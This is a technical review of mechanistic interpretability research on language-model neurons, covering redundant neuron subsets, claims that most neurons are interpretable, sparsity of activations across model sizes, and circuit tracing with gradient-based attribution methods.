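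Neurons with nearly additive effects on a model's preference can still be redundant in determining its answer. Changing all twelve of Yavuz's neurons made a model prefer the intermediate step of a two-step question in 28 cases across three models. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do the same. We would expect this if the effects add up and the answer changes once their sum passes a threshold. For example, if the right answer leads by 3 and each of four neurons can reduce the lead by 2, any two of them can change the answer, so the first two would be enough, and so would the last two.

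This pattern was more common when the right answer's lead was small. Alternatives existed in 13 of those 15 cases and in four of the other 13, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for a small lead after seeing some of the results. So finding a group of neurons that changes an answer doesn't show that it is the only group that could.

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) measures synergy, which is information that two components carry jointly but neither carries alone. The middle layers of several language models had the most synergy between attention heads, and adding noise to the most synergistic heads reduced accuracy on maths problems more than adding noise to random ones. But the synergy scores are based only on the heads' activity, so they don't show whether the heads' effects on the output add. *Interpreting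 Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks an MLP layer's weights into parts and estimates how often two parts feed strongly into the same neurons at the same time. A small set of parts overlapped with nearly all the others, but the measure doesn't show how much these overlaps affect the output.

### Too many combinations?

The main objection to studying interactions is that there are too many to test. One layer of Qwen3-8B has 12,288 neurons and therefore 2¹²²⁸⁸ subsets, a number with 3,700 digits. The layer has about 75 million pairs of neurons, and the whole model has about 98 billion. Even for the twelve attention heads in a layer of GPT-2, *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) kept only single and pair terms to avoid handling all 4,096 subsets.

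The usual reply is that only a few subsets of neurons may matter, but whether a short list of interactions is enough has to be tested for each network. However many neurons there are, only a limited number of subsets can have large Fourier coefficients. If the output always lies between −1 and 1, the squared coefficients add up to at most 1, so no more than 100 of them can be 0.1 or larger in size. But these large coefficients may not explain most of the output, because the rest could be spread over billions of tiny ones.

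Results are encouraging for finding interactions between words in a model's input. In "Her acting never fails to impress", a method that scores words separately gives "never" and "fails" positive scores, although the positive meaning comes from the two together. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) found interactions like this in inputs with up to about 1,000 parts, whereas earlier methods could handle about 20. Its follow-up, *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), needed only about 200 coefficients to describe a model's output as faithfully as the full set it had extracted. It also found that important large sets of input parts usually contain important smaller ones, and used this to cut the number of tests about tenfold.

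Butler and colleagues applied the same method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The model kept more of its accuracy on history questions when they chose which heads to remove using interactions rather than single effects. They didn't test individual neurons, which are far more numerous. Their shortcut also works badly when a large set matters but its smaller subsets don't, as with XOR. The Goldreich–Levin search can find XOR, because it estimates the total for all the sets that contain a neuron, but it needs enough samples. With 96 noise inputs and 50 samples, Activation Spectroscopy reliably found only the largest coefficients.

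Researchers who already know part of a mechanism can avoid most of the search. Gong and colleagues remove the known part, then measure how much more effect ablating each remaining component has. They prove that this change is the sum of the component's interactions, of every size, with the removed part. The number of measurements grows in proportion to the number of components, not the number of subsets. For the 141 GPT-2 heads outside the known part, the method takes 284 measurements.

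When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best standard method they tested on the intact network. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance. The method therefore takes little effort only for someone who already knows which components to remove first.

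## Can single neurons in today's models be understood?

Interactions between neurons are easier to study when researchers know what each neuron does. In 2023, they knew this for very few neurons in language models. By late 2026, researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally, could describe most of the neurons they sampled, and their descriptions often predicted when a neuron would fire strongly. There is less evidence that the descriptions hold for weak activations and unusual text. In large models, predicting a single token can also require hundreds of thousands of neurons.

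### The scores of 2023

Cammarata recalls two discouraging results from that year. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic researchers studied a small one-layer language model and scored how well its neurons could be explained, on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Cammarata had also started a project at OpenAI that used language models to explain other models' neurons. About 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

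These numbers are not directly comparable with the much higher ones from 2026, because the models, the tools and the standard for a good explanation all changed in between. The median is also a crude measure, since it shows only that at least half of the neurons scored 0. Cammarata's work on InceptionV1, the image classifier that provided the field's standard examples of polysemantic neurons, is more useful for separating the causes.

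### A neuron for cats and cars

The most famous polysemantic neuron, 4e:55 in InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. According to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on Cammarata's essay, the neuron also responds to the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame and V-shaped sprays from fireboats. Round things, such as balls and wheels, lower its activation.

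Researchers had missed this partly because of feature visualisation, a method that creates an image by repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise a neuron's activation. The image can include details that raise the activation but have little to do with the neuron's main function. InceptionV1's training photographs included many cats and dogs, so the artificial images included whiskers and fur. Cammarata's team kept the search closer to the way real images activate the network, and also looked at what lowers the activation.

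The inputs that lower the neuron's activation are a useful check. If the neuron simply stored "cat" and "car" together, there would be no reason for round objects to lower it. Still, anyone who tries hard enough can find something a few pictures have in common, so the V-shape reading needs a test it could fail. The foxes and fireboats are a start, but no figure is given for how many V-shaped objects leave the neuron inactive.

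Cammarata has also re-examined the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper by Chris Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, described a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They concluded that the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. If so, some later neuron would have to compute a weighted sum of the dog neurons that was high for cars and low for dogs, but Cammarata now reports that none does.

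The supposed dog neurons seem to detect objects that face the camera and look symmetrical, whether those are dogs or cars. 高 describes experiments that indicated this, in which automated agents traced the circuit and cut connections in it. The experiments also indicated that later circuits for both dogs and cars use this signal. A later neuron can then detect a car seen from the front by ordinary composition, combining "car" with "facing the camera".

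It was the only circuit of this kind that Cammarata ever saw, and he knows of no other published example. The toy models were supposed to explain something that researchers had already found in a real network, but the best-known case now looks like a mistake. Superposition may still occur in trained networks, and the toy models remain clear examples of it.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" as an alternative explanation for most neurons that respond to several things. During training, a neuron starts responding to inputs that resemble ones it already responds to, and each new input can lead to others. One neuron in a language model detected the sound "iy", then the word "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". 高 gives a longer chain, in which a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers extends to other yellow things, then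 round things, dogs in flower fields and eventually broccoli.

Superposition and recursive generalization make different predictions about which concepts share a neuron. Under superposition, concepts can share a neuron if they rarely occur together, as in the toy models, so the list of things that activate a neuron would reveal almost nothing about how the network works. If neurons instead take on new concepts in small steps, as recursive generalization predicts, the list reflects what the network treats as similar, and researchers can learn from it.

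A chain with enough steps can connect almost any two things, so someone who saw only rapeseed and broccoli at the end of training could invent a path between them whether or not the network had followed it. Records from during training are better evidence because they show whether the intermediate responses appeared, and in what order. Cammarata reports that the pattern held in every case that could be observed. When InceptionV1 was retrained with its original design, even the hardest neurons to interpret that Cammarata could find were growing into "reasonable, adjacent territory".

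Recursive generalization doesn't make a neuron unambiguous, either. A later neuron that received only the "iy" neuron's activation couldn't distinguish "diy" from "do it yourself". It would also need input from other neurons.

### InceptionV1 with more room and with less

When researchers first studied the last layer of InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of its neurons (高 estimates 5%). Cammarata retrained the network with the same size and training data, but added architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. 高 reports that better tools also considerably raised the share of interpretable neurons in the original network.

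Colin and colleagues' tests illustrate how much the answer depends on the standard for understanding a neuron. Their participants seemed to recognise what a single neuron in ResNet50 responded to in only about half of the trials. They had only a small set of example images to go on, whereas Cammarata spent months with these networks. ResNet50 is also more modern than InceptionV1, which may have affected the result.

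Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. The small versions had one neuron that responded to many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for specific kinds. Superposition predicts instead that unrelated concepts would start to share neurons in the small versions as space ran out.

A more extreme experiment reduced one early layer, 3b, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no bypass, so everything the later layers received had to pass through those ten neurons. According to 高, all ten were interpretable, and each responded to a broader range of features than the original neurons did. One responded to curves and rings in general and replaced about ten detectors for curves at different angles.

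This is weaker evidence against superposition than it appears. Superposition in the toy models required rare features, and curves are in nearly every photograph, so the theory wouldn't predict much superposition in an early layer, even a small one. The experiment with networks of different sizes is more informative because it involved kinds of car, which are much rarer than curves.

### Two poles for each neuron

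Cammarata's main figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The figures are for "poles" rather than neurons. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has a positive and a negative pole.

Negative activations matter because most recent language models use a type of neuron called SwiGLU. It computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one of them (the gate) through a function called SiLU, and multiplies the results. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero:

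| Gate | Gate after SiLU | Other sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 2.86 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | −0.14 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −0.14 | −2 | 0.28 |

When the gate is open, the sign of the other sum determines whether the neuron adds its fixed vector to the residual stream or subtracts it. Positive and negative activations therefore have opposite effects and never occur at the same time, which is a good reason to describe them separately.

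Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The results were similar for other models, including some with trillions of parameters.

Counting poles gives a higher figure than counting neurons would. A neuron that fired positively for one thing and negatively for something unrelated would count as two clean poles, although many researchers would call it polysemantic. If 90% of poles have one main function and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles are clean in 81% of neurons. Even a small unexplained share also amounts to many poles. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, has 884,736 poles, so a rate of 2–4% would leave about 18,000 to 35,000 unexplained.

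### What counts as one job?

The percentages also depend on the cutoff below which researchers ignore activations. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron that responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to stories of other voyages and to steam engines and other technology of the period. Suppose that passages about the ship give activations from 6 to 10, other voyages from 3 to 5, and steam engines from 2 to 4. The neuron would count as responding only to the ship if the cutoff were half the maximum, but to all three related subjects if it were a fifth.

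A cutoff can be a fraction of the neuron's maximum activation, as here, or a percentile of its activations, and the choice affects neurons differently. If the cutoff keeps the 3% of tokens on which a neuron is most active, nearly all of them will be background noise for a neuron that fires on one token in 10,000. For a neuron that fires on 20% of tokens, the same cutoff leaves out 85% of the tokens it fires on. Cammarata would rather use each neuron's natural range than one rule for all neurons. That is sensible for understanding a neuron, but it leaves more to the auditor's judgement.

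Mistakes in the tools can make neurons look more arbitrary than they are. An automated tool listed several unrelated functions for the *Titanic* neuron, but in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it considered only the preceding text. In the sets of neurons that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures when judged only by their strong activations, though these samples were small.

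Cammarata puts little weight on any single score and included one mainly because early readers wanted a rough number. Cammarata cares more about why different things activate the same neuron. But the headline figure depends on ignoring weak activations, which is reasonable only if the model hardly uses them.

### How much do weak activations matter?

Tigges and colleagues tested this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its MLP neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token. For every token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%.

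Most of a neuron's influence on later layers came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. The researchers could also describe these activations most precisely.

Particular abilities can still be damaged when the average loss is small. Tigges and colleagues restored reasoning with "double-negative" activations, in which the gate and the other sum are both below zero. SiLU keeps the gate's contribution small in such cases, as in the last row of the table, so a rule that selects activations by strength will usually discard them. Weak activations may therefore need their own description in some tasks.

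### Modes

Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron by its modes, the distinct roles it plays in the network's computations. To find these, they trace which earlier neurons drive the neuron's activation in a given context and which later neurons use its output, then group similar patterns together. Most neurons have one mode, or one that accounts for nearly all of their effect. The rest have only a few, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

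One neuron, for example, responds mostly to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes. A simplified version shows how the same output could serve both. Suppose the neuron adds 2 to the input of each of two later detectors, one for Colorado and one for tornadoes, and each detector fires when its total input is above 3. If the text is about US states, other neurons add another 2 to the Colorado detector, so only that detector fires. If the text is about storms, the extra 2 goes to the tornado detector instead.

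In this example, the neuron's effect on the tornado detector depends on what other neurons are doing. The neuron and the storm context can activate the detector together, but neither can alone, as in AND. Describing a neuron by its modes therefore partly describes its interactions with other neurons. A reader given only the label "Colorado or tornado", without the connections, would know when the neuron fires but not what its firing does in a particular text.

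*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku et al., 2024) splits a polysemantic neuron into several "virtual" neurons, each with its own circuit. *NeuronScope* (2026) takes the texts that activate a neuron, groups them by meaning, and has language-model agents write and refine an explanation for each group. One neuron's groups included one for statements about causes and another for uses of prepositions.

Grouping by meaning is simpler, but it can give different answers from grouping by connections. The two directions for "green" in a Claude model responded to similar text but fed into different later computations, and a single neuron could feed into each of those computations at different times. The meaning of the text may be enough to predict when a neuron fires, but the connections are more useful for predicting what happens if someone switches it off.

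Researchers disagree about how often a neuron's several roles matter. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still treat neurons as polysemantic, with each activation contributing to several features depending on the context. Shone and Dunlap, who also worked with Anthropic, found a neuron making two unrelated contributions at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The two positions are closer than they seem if a neuron can have several roles across all text but usually only one in any given sentence.

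Turner and colleagues raise a further problem that good labels wouldn't solve. Components share the limited space of the residual stream, so two components can have a strong connection in the weights even if they are never active together. They call such a weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. A researcher who read the connections directly from the weights would find many that the model doesn't use, so it matters that modes come from tracing the network on actual text.

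### How well do the descriptions predict?

A description is more convincing if it predicts something new. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents study neurons and describe them in words, then had another model use the descriptions to make three kinds of prediction.

In the simplest test, the model judged whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text, but random passages are easy to rule out. The description "ships" would do well for the *Titanic* neuron, because few random passages mention ships. A model that is accurate on a balanced test can also raise many false alarms in ordinary use. If a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the model is right 95% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't, the neuron will fire in only about 2% of the passages the model selects.

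In a harder test, the model simulated the neuron's activation token by token where the neuron was strongly active. The researchers ablated the neuron, put the simulated activations in its place, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The simulations repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible simulation could repair. If that maximum were 80% of the total damage, they would have repaired about 58% of the total. This test provides the best evidence of the three, because the simulated activations had to be useful to the rest of the model.

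Using the descriptions, a model also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions must capture more than a list of known examples. But text written to maximise an activation has the same weakness as a neuron's top images, because it can miss other things the neuron responds to. The direction that mixed dogs with cars would also pass this test. A picture with an unusually strong dog signal would activate it more than any ordinary picture, without showing that it also responds to cars.

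Neurons chosen with the help of such descriptions can also be used to detect harmful text. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, they did this better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Reading a neuron by its activation range

If a neuron responds to several concepts, the size of its activation may help tell them apart. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found that even neurons strongly linked to one concept consistently responded to others. But each concept's activations clustered around a different value, often in roughly a bell curve, and the clusters hardly overlapped.

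Suppose a neuron's activation averages 2 on text about sport and 5 on text about law, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. Switching off the neuron would affect both subjects. Setting its activation to zero only when it lies between 4 and 6 would remove about 95% of its activity on legal text and almost none on sport. Haider and colleagues tested edits like this and found that they could change how a model handles a target concept, with substantially less harm to other concepts and to general performance than switching off the whole neuron causes.

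The result could mean that the neuron's different values stand for unrelated concepts. It could also mean that the neuron responds to one property that the concepts have to different degrees, as a V-shape detector might respond more to a fox than to a cat. The edit would work equally well in both cases, but the neuron would have several functions only in the first. The *Titanic* neuron fits the second explanation, because it responds most strongly to the ship and less strongly to related subjects.

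Activation ranges also separate the tested concepts from each other more easily than from all other text. Suppose legal text makes up one token in 1,000, and 1% of all other tokens give an activation between 4 and 6. Only about 9% of the tokens in that range would be legal text, even if the clusters for law and sport didn't overlap. Identifying the concept would require other neurons as well.

### Larger models use more neurons per token

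Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many of the most active neurons each model must keep on each token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%.

In all four families of dense models (those without separate experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rose about twentyfold:

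| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

These numbers are a serious problem for explaining a model's output by reading a list of labelled neurons. At ten seconds each, the descriptions of 286,000 neurons would take 33 days to read, and that covers only one token. The numbers are less of a problem for Cammarata's claim, which is about what each neuron does, because a network could have a clear description for every neuron and still use a great many of them at once.

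Some of the increase may come from how the limit works. A 2.9% rise in loss is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3 but only 0.058 for a better model with a loss of 2, so larger models have to stay closer to their original predictions. This probably can't explain a twentyfold increase, but it could matter for Granite.

The study also found that the 92.2% figure depends on which neurons one counts. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons (7.8%) in the experts that the router had chosen. They also kept all the neurons in a "shared" expert that processes every token. If those are counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all of the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same limit, which is still sparser than any of the Gemma 3 models.

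Neurons in a mixture-of-experts model may also look selective because of the router. If an expert receives only computer code, every neuron in it will seem to respond only to code. In two such models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping of tokens with one from a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting. This may not be true of the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is. inneratom-ai hasn't tested that model yet, and plans to study Cammarata's 90% figure next.

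### Unusual text, and the rest of the model

A description of a neuron can be accurate for the text researchers tested it on and wrong for other text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that this matters because one of the original reasons for studying a model's internals was to anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations. The author recommends testing the methods on text such as gibberish, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, and prompts designed to get around its safety training. The author also proposes that, at a minimum, an explanation should tell researchers more than they would learn from reading the prompt.

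Averages are a poor guide to such cases. If a change doubled the loss on 2.9% of tokens and had no effect on the rest, the average loss would rise by only 2.9%, assuming those tokens had average loss before the change. So dropping the weak activations could have ruined the model's predictions on a few rare kinds of text and left the overall result the same. This worry is not just theoretical, since Shone and Dunlap list earlier work in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the dataset. Someone whose texts never mentioned the *Titanic* would think the *Titanic* neuron responded to sea voyages.

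Other critics doubt how much labelled neurons contribute to understanding a model. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and thought the essay would give the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture.

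Calling it a "hunch" was fairer in October, when the article appeared, than it is now. Tigges and colleagues published their measurements three weeks later, and some of those tests could have counted against neurons. Hilton's objection is harder to answer with better labels. His 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Both could be roughly right if researchers can say what most neurons respond to but can rarely explain how thousands of them together produce an answer. Cammarata told *MIT Technology Review* that some people had taken the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

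## How do neurons combine to produce one answer?

To explain why a model gave a particular answer, researchers have to find the neurons that produced it and work out how they affected each other. Even a good description of every individual neuron wouldn't show this. Circuit tracing estimates each neuron's contribution to the answer, keeps the neurons that contribute most, and tests them as a group. On a simple grammar task, about 200 neurons account for nearly all of a language model's preference between two verbs. But the estimates can miss neurons that can substitute for each other, and there are far more connections between neurons to list than neurons.

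### Tracing a circuit step by step

Researchers start by choosing a number that measures the behaviour. For example, the next word after "The secretaries near the cars" could be "have" but not "has". A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, so a natural measure is the logit of "have" minus the logit of "has".

The next step is to measure how much each neuron contributes to this difference. The direct method is to replace a neuron's activation with its value on a contrasting prompt, such as "The secretary near the cars", and run the rest of the model again. This takes a separate run for each neuron. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, and Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token, so a six-token prompt has about 2.75 million neurons to test.

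Gradients give an estimate for all of them at once. A neuron's gradient *g* is the rate at which the measure changes when its activation changes slightly. If the activation is *a* on the original prompt and *a*′ on the contrasting one, the estimated effect of the replacement is

(*a*′ − *a*) × *g*

If the activation would fall from 2 to 0.5 and the gradient is 0.4, the measure should fall by about 0.6. Making these estimates for the whole model takes only one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which calculates the gradients.

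Researchers then keep the neurons with the largest estimates and test them in the real model, using two scores:

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit alone) − *m*(none)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(none))

completeness = (*m*(model without circuit) − *m*(none)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(none))

Here *m* is the average of the measure over many prompts. Arora and colleagues remove a neuron by setting its activation to its average over the dataset, and "none" means that they removed every candidate. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. Suppose *m* is 4.5 for the full model, 0.5 with every candidate removed, 4.1 for the circuit alone, and 0.9 for the model without the circuit. Then the faithfulness is 0.9 and the completeness is 0.1.

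Chen and colleagues show why one score isn't enough. In the table, neurons A and B are both on in the intact model, and removing a neuron switches it off:

| The output needs | Neurons in the circuit | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 0 | 0 |
| A or B | A | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | A, B | 1 | 0 |
| A or B | A, B | 1 | 0 |

Tests of faithfulness detect missing components that are necessary for the output, while tests of completeness detect missing backups. A search that rewards only faithfulness and small size will tend to leave out backups, because one member of each redundant group is enough to reproduce the output.

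### Better estimates than a plain gradient

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, so it can give a poor estimate of what happens when an activation is replaced, which can be a large change. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared gradient estimates with the results of actually replacing activations, using 100 prompts in which the model has to work out who received something, as in the sentence about Mary and John. For the outputs of MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006, meaning the estimates had almost no linear relationship to the actual effects. With their own method, relevance patching (RelP), the correlation was 0.956.

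RelP keeps the formula above but changes how the gradient passes backwards through the model's non-linear steps. It treats part of each step as a constant, so the rest becomes a weighted sum. One such step is normalisation, which rescales a transformer's residual stream before a layer uses it. Suppose the stream has only two numbers, 3 and 4. Normalisation divides both by the length of the vector, 5, so a later neuron that takes the first number as input receives 0.6.

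| Number removed | Actual change in the reading | Plain gradient's estimate | RelP's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.6 | −0.38 | −0.6 |
| 4 | +0.4 | +0.38 | 0 |

The plain estimates always add up to zero here, because multiplying the whole stream by the same amount leaves the normalised version unchanged. RelP treats the 5 as a constant, so its estimates add up to the reading. It gives the exact effect of the 3 but misses the effect of the 4, which changes the reading only by changing the scale. This error should usually be small in a real model, where each neuron contributes a small part of the stream.

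RelP uses another rule for SwiGLU neurons, which multiply two sums. Ignoring the SiLU function, suppose the sums are 3 and 2, so the activation is 6. Multiplying each sum by its gradient gives 3 × 2 and 2 × 3, which total 12, twice the activation. RelP halves both, giving each sum a score of 3. Shapley values would give the same even split and have the same weakness. The scores look like separate contributions that add up to 6, but removing either sum would reduce the activation to 0 because the two are multiplied.

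Plain gradients sometimes work as well as RelP. In an appendix, Arora and colleagues report a benchmark for finding circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers in Llama 3.1. RelP and a plain gradient method both averaged 0.08 over five tasks, on a scale where 0 is perfect and random selection scores 0.74. RelP's advantage seems to depend heavily on the model and the kind of component.

### About 200 neurons for a verb

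Arora and colleagues used circuit tracing to question the belief that neurons are too entangled to make good circuits. Earlier comparisons had favoured sparse autoencoders, but they tested them against MLP outputs, the numbers that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream, instead of neuron activations. Unlike neuron activations, these outputs have no privileged basis. In Llama 3.1 8B, each of a layer's 4,096 outputs is a weighted sum of 14,336 neuron activations. A neuron that does one clear thing can change most of the outputs slightly, so a circuit built from outputs has to include a great many of them to capture that neuron's effect.

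Circuits built from activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from outputs. The highest-scoring outputs were also concentrated in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring neurons were spread more evenly through the model.

The test used four kinds of sentence in which a verb has to agree with its subject. Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of prompts to find a circuit and 40 new pairs to test it. When they scored neurons by integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several activation values, autoencoder directions gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons did. When they switched to RelP, the difference disappeared. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Neurons were also competitive with autoencoders in two of Google's Gemma 2 models.

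The comparison favored the autoencoders in one respect, because Arora and colleagues let a circuit include whatever an autoencoder had failed to reconstruct and counted this remainder as a single item, even though nobody had interpreted it. But they tested only existing autoencoders, so the result doesn't rule out that circuits built from a better set of directions would have fewer items than circuits built from neurons.

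At the subject ("secretaries") and the preposition after it, most of the important neurons in the circuit are in the middle layers and track whether the noun is plural. One of them fires on plural nouns in several languages. At the last word before the verb ("cars"), the important neurons are in the last layers and make singular or plural verbs more likely. Attention must carry the information about the subject from the earlier words to "cars".

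The automatic labels often hide this. The highest-scoring neuron at the subject has one label for positive activations, about the Portuguese word "podem" ("they can"), and a vague one for negative activations, about references to objects or concepts. When Arora and colleagues looked at the texts that activate the neuron, they saw that its negative activations mark plural subjects in English. Someone who read only the labels would probably have dismissed one of the most important neurons as irrelevant.

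A circuit of 200 neurons explains less than it may seem to. The measure compares only the singular and plural forms of a verb, so the circuit doesn't explain why the model expects a verb at all. Replacing a neuron's activation with its average also has no effect if the neuron is equally active on every prompt, so this method can't detect neurons like those Yavuz found in questions about capital cities. And because the scores use averages over prompts, errors can cancel. A circuit that produced 150% of the model's preference on half the prompts and 50% on the other half could still have a faithfulness of 1.

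### From Dallas to Austin

Longer chains of reasoning are a harder test. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used directions learned by a relative of the sparse autoencoder to trace how one of the company's models names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. Arora and colleagues repeated the study with neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 questions of this type.

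For the Dallas question, they kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens. This left 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. The 23 fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These groups matched the categories from Anthropic's study, which used a different model and method.

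Arora and colleagues then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group. Changing any group except "state" changed the model's most likely answer, usually as expected from the group's label. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

This is good evidence that the groups affect the steps their labels describe. It is weaker evidence about how much they contribute in normal use, since a multiplier of −4 reverses a neuron's effect and makes it four times as strong. It also doesn't show that the 23 neurons would be enough on their own. The other 234 also met the threshold, and Arora and colleagues had already excluded 12 neurons that were active in every dataset and at many tokens. Those 12 may carry little information about Texas, but the model could still depend on them.

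Arora and colleagues varied a single "say a capital" neuron over a narrower range, from zero to twice its normal activation. For most of the 50 questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". A single neuron can therefore determine whether the model takes the last step, from the state to its capital.

The same approach worked for adding two numbers below 100. Some neurons contributed mainly when the answer ended in a particular digit. For each of the ten possible final digits, Arora and colleagues found a neuron that distinguished well between answers that ended in that digit and answers that didn't. Other neurons depended on the tens digit. This is a distributed code in which each part has a clear meaning. With one neuron per digit in each place, 20 neurons could identify 100 two-digit endings, and each neuron would help represent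 ten of them. The neuron for a final 5 can't distinguish 35 from 95, but "ends in 5" still fully describes its role.

### Different inputs, same output

Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron by what it adds to the residual stream, whereas most descriptions list what makes it fire. A neuron's contribution is always the same vector multiplied by its activation, so the context can change only the contribution's size and sign. A neuron that fires on unrelated texts can therefore still have the same effect in each of them.

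The neuron that promotes "John" for both a password-cracking program and a Gospel is an example. An automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention the name. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its vector. Someone who considered only its positive activations would wrongly conclude that it suppresses "John".

Shone and Dunlap interpreted these vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which uses gradients averaged over many tokens to read out the concepts represented in a model's middle layers. From these readings, they estimated that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. They checked the readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

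inneratom-ai measured that the largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for each token. If even this low rate held for all of them, up to about 2,900 would be making two unrelated contributions. The J-lens also applies one fixed formula at each layer, so it can't show that a contribution means different things in different contexts, as it does for the Colorado and tornado neuron that Tigges and colleagues studied. The average can also be unreliable. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for October 2026, some tokens contribute very noisy gradients, and an improved version of the lens works mostly by discarding them.

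Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers. This makes circuits easier to read. If neurons in layers 6 and 21 both push towards Texas, researchers can usually compare their contributions without translating between layers.

### Spread out but readable

Models recall facts through several paths, so their recall is harder to disrupt than the "say a capital" neuron might suggest. To make a model get a fact wrong, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons, generally ones related to that fact.

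The two findings are compatible. When the "say a capital" neuron changed the answer from "Austin" to "Texas", the model stopped one step early, but it may still have represented Austin as the capital of Texas. Making it represent Houston as the capital would be a different kind of change.

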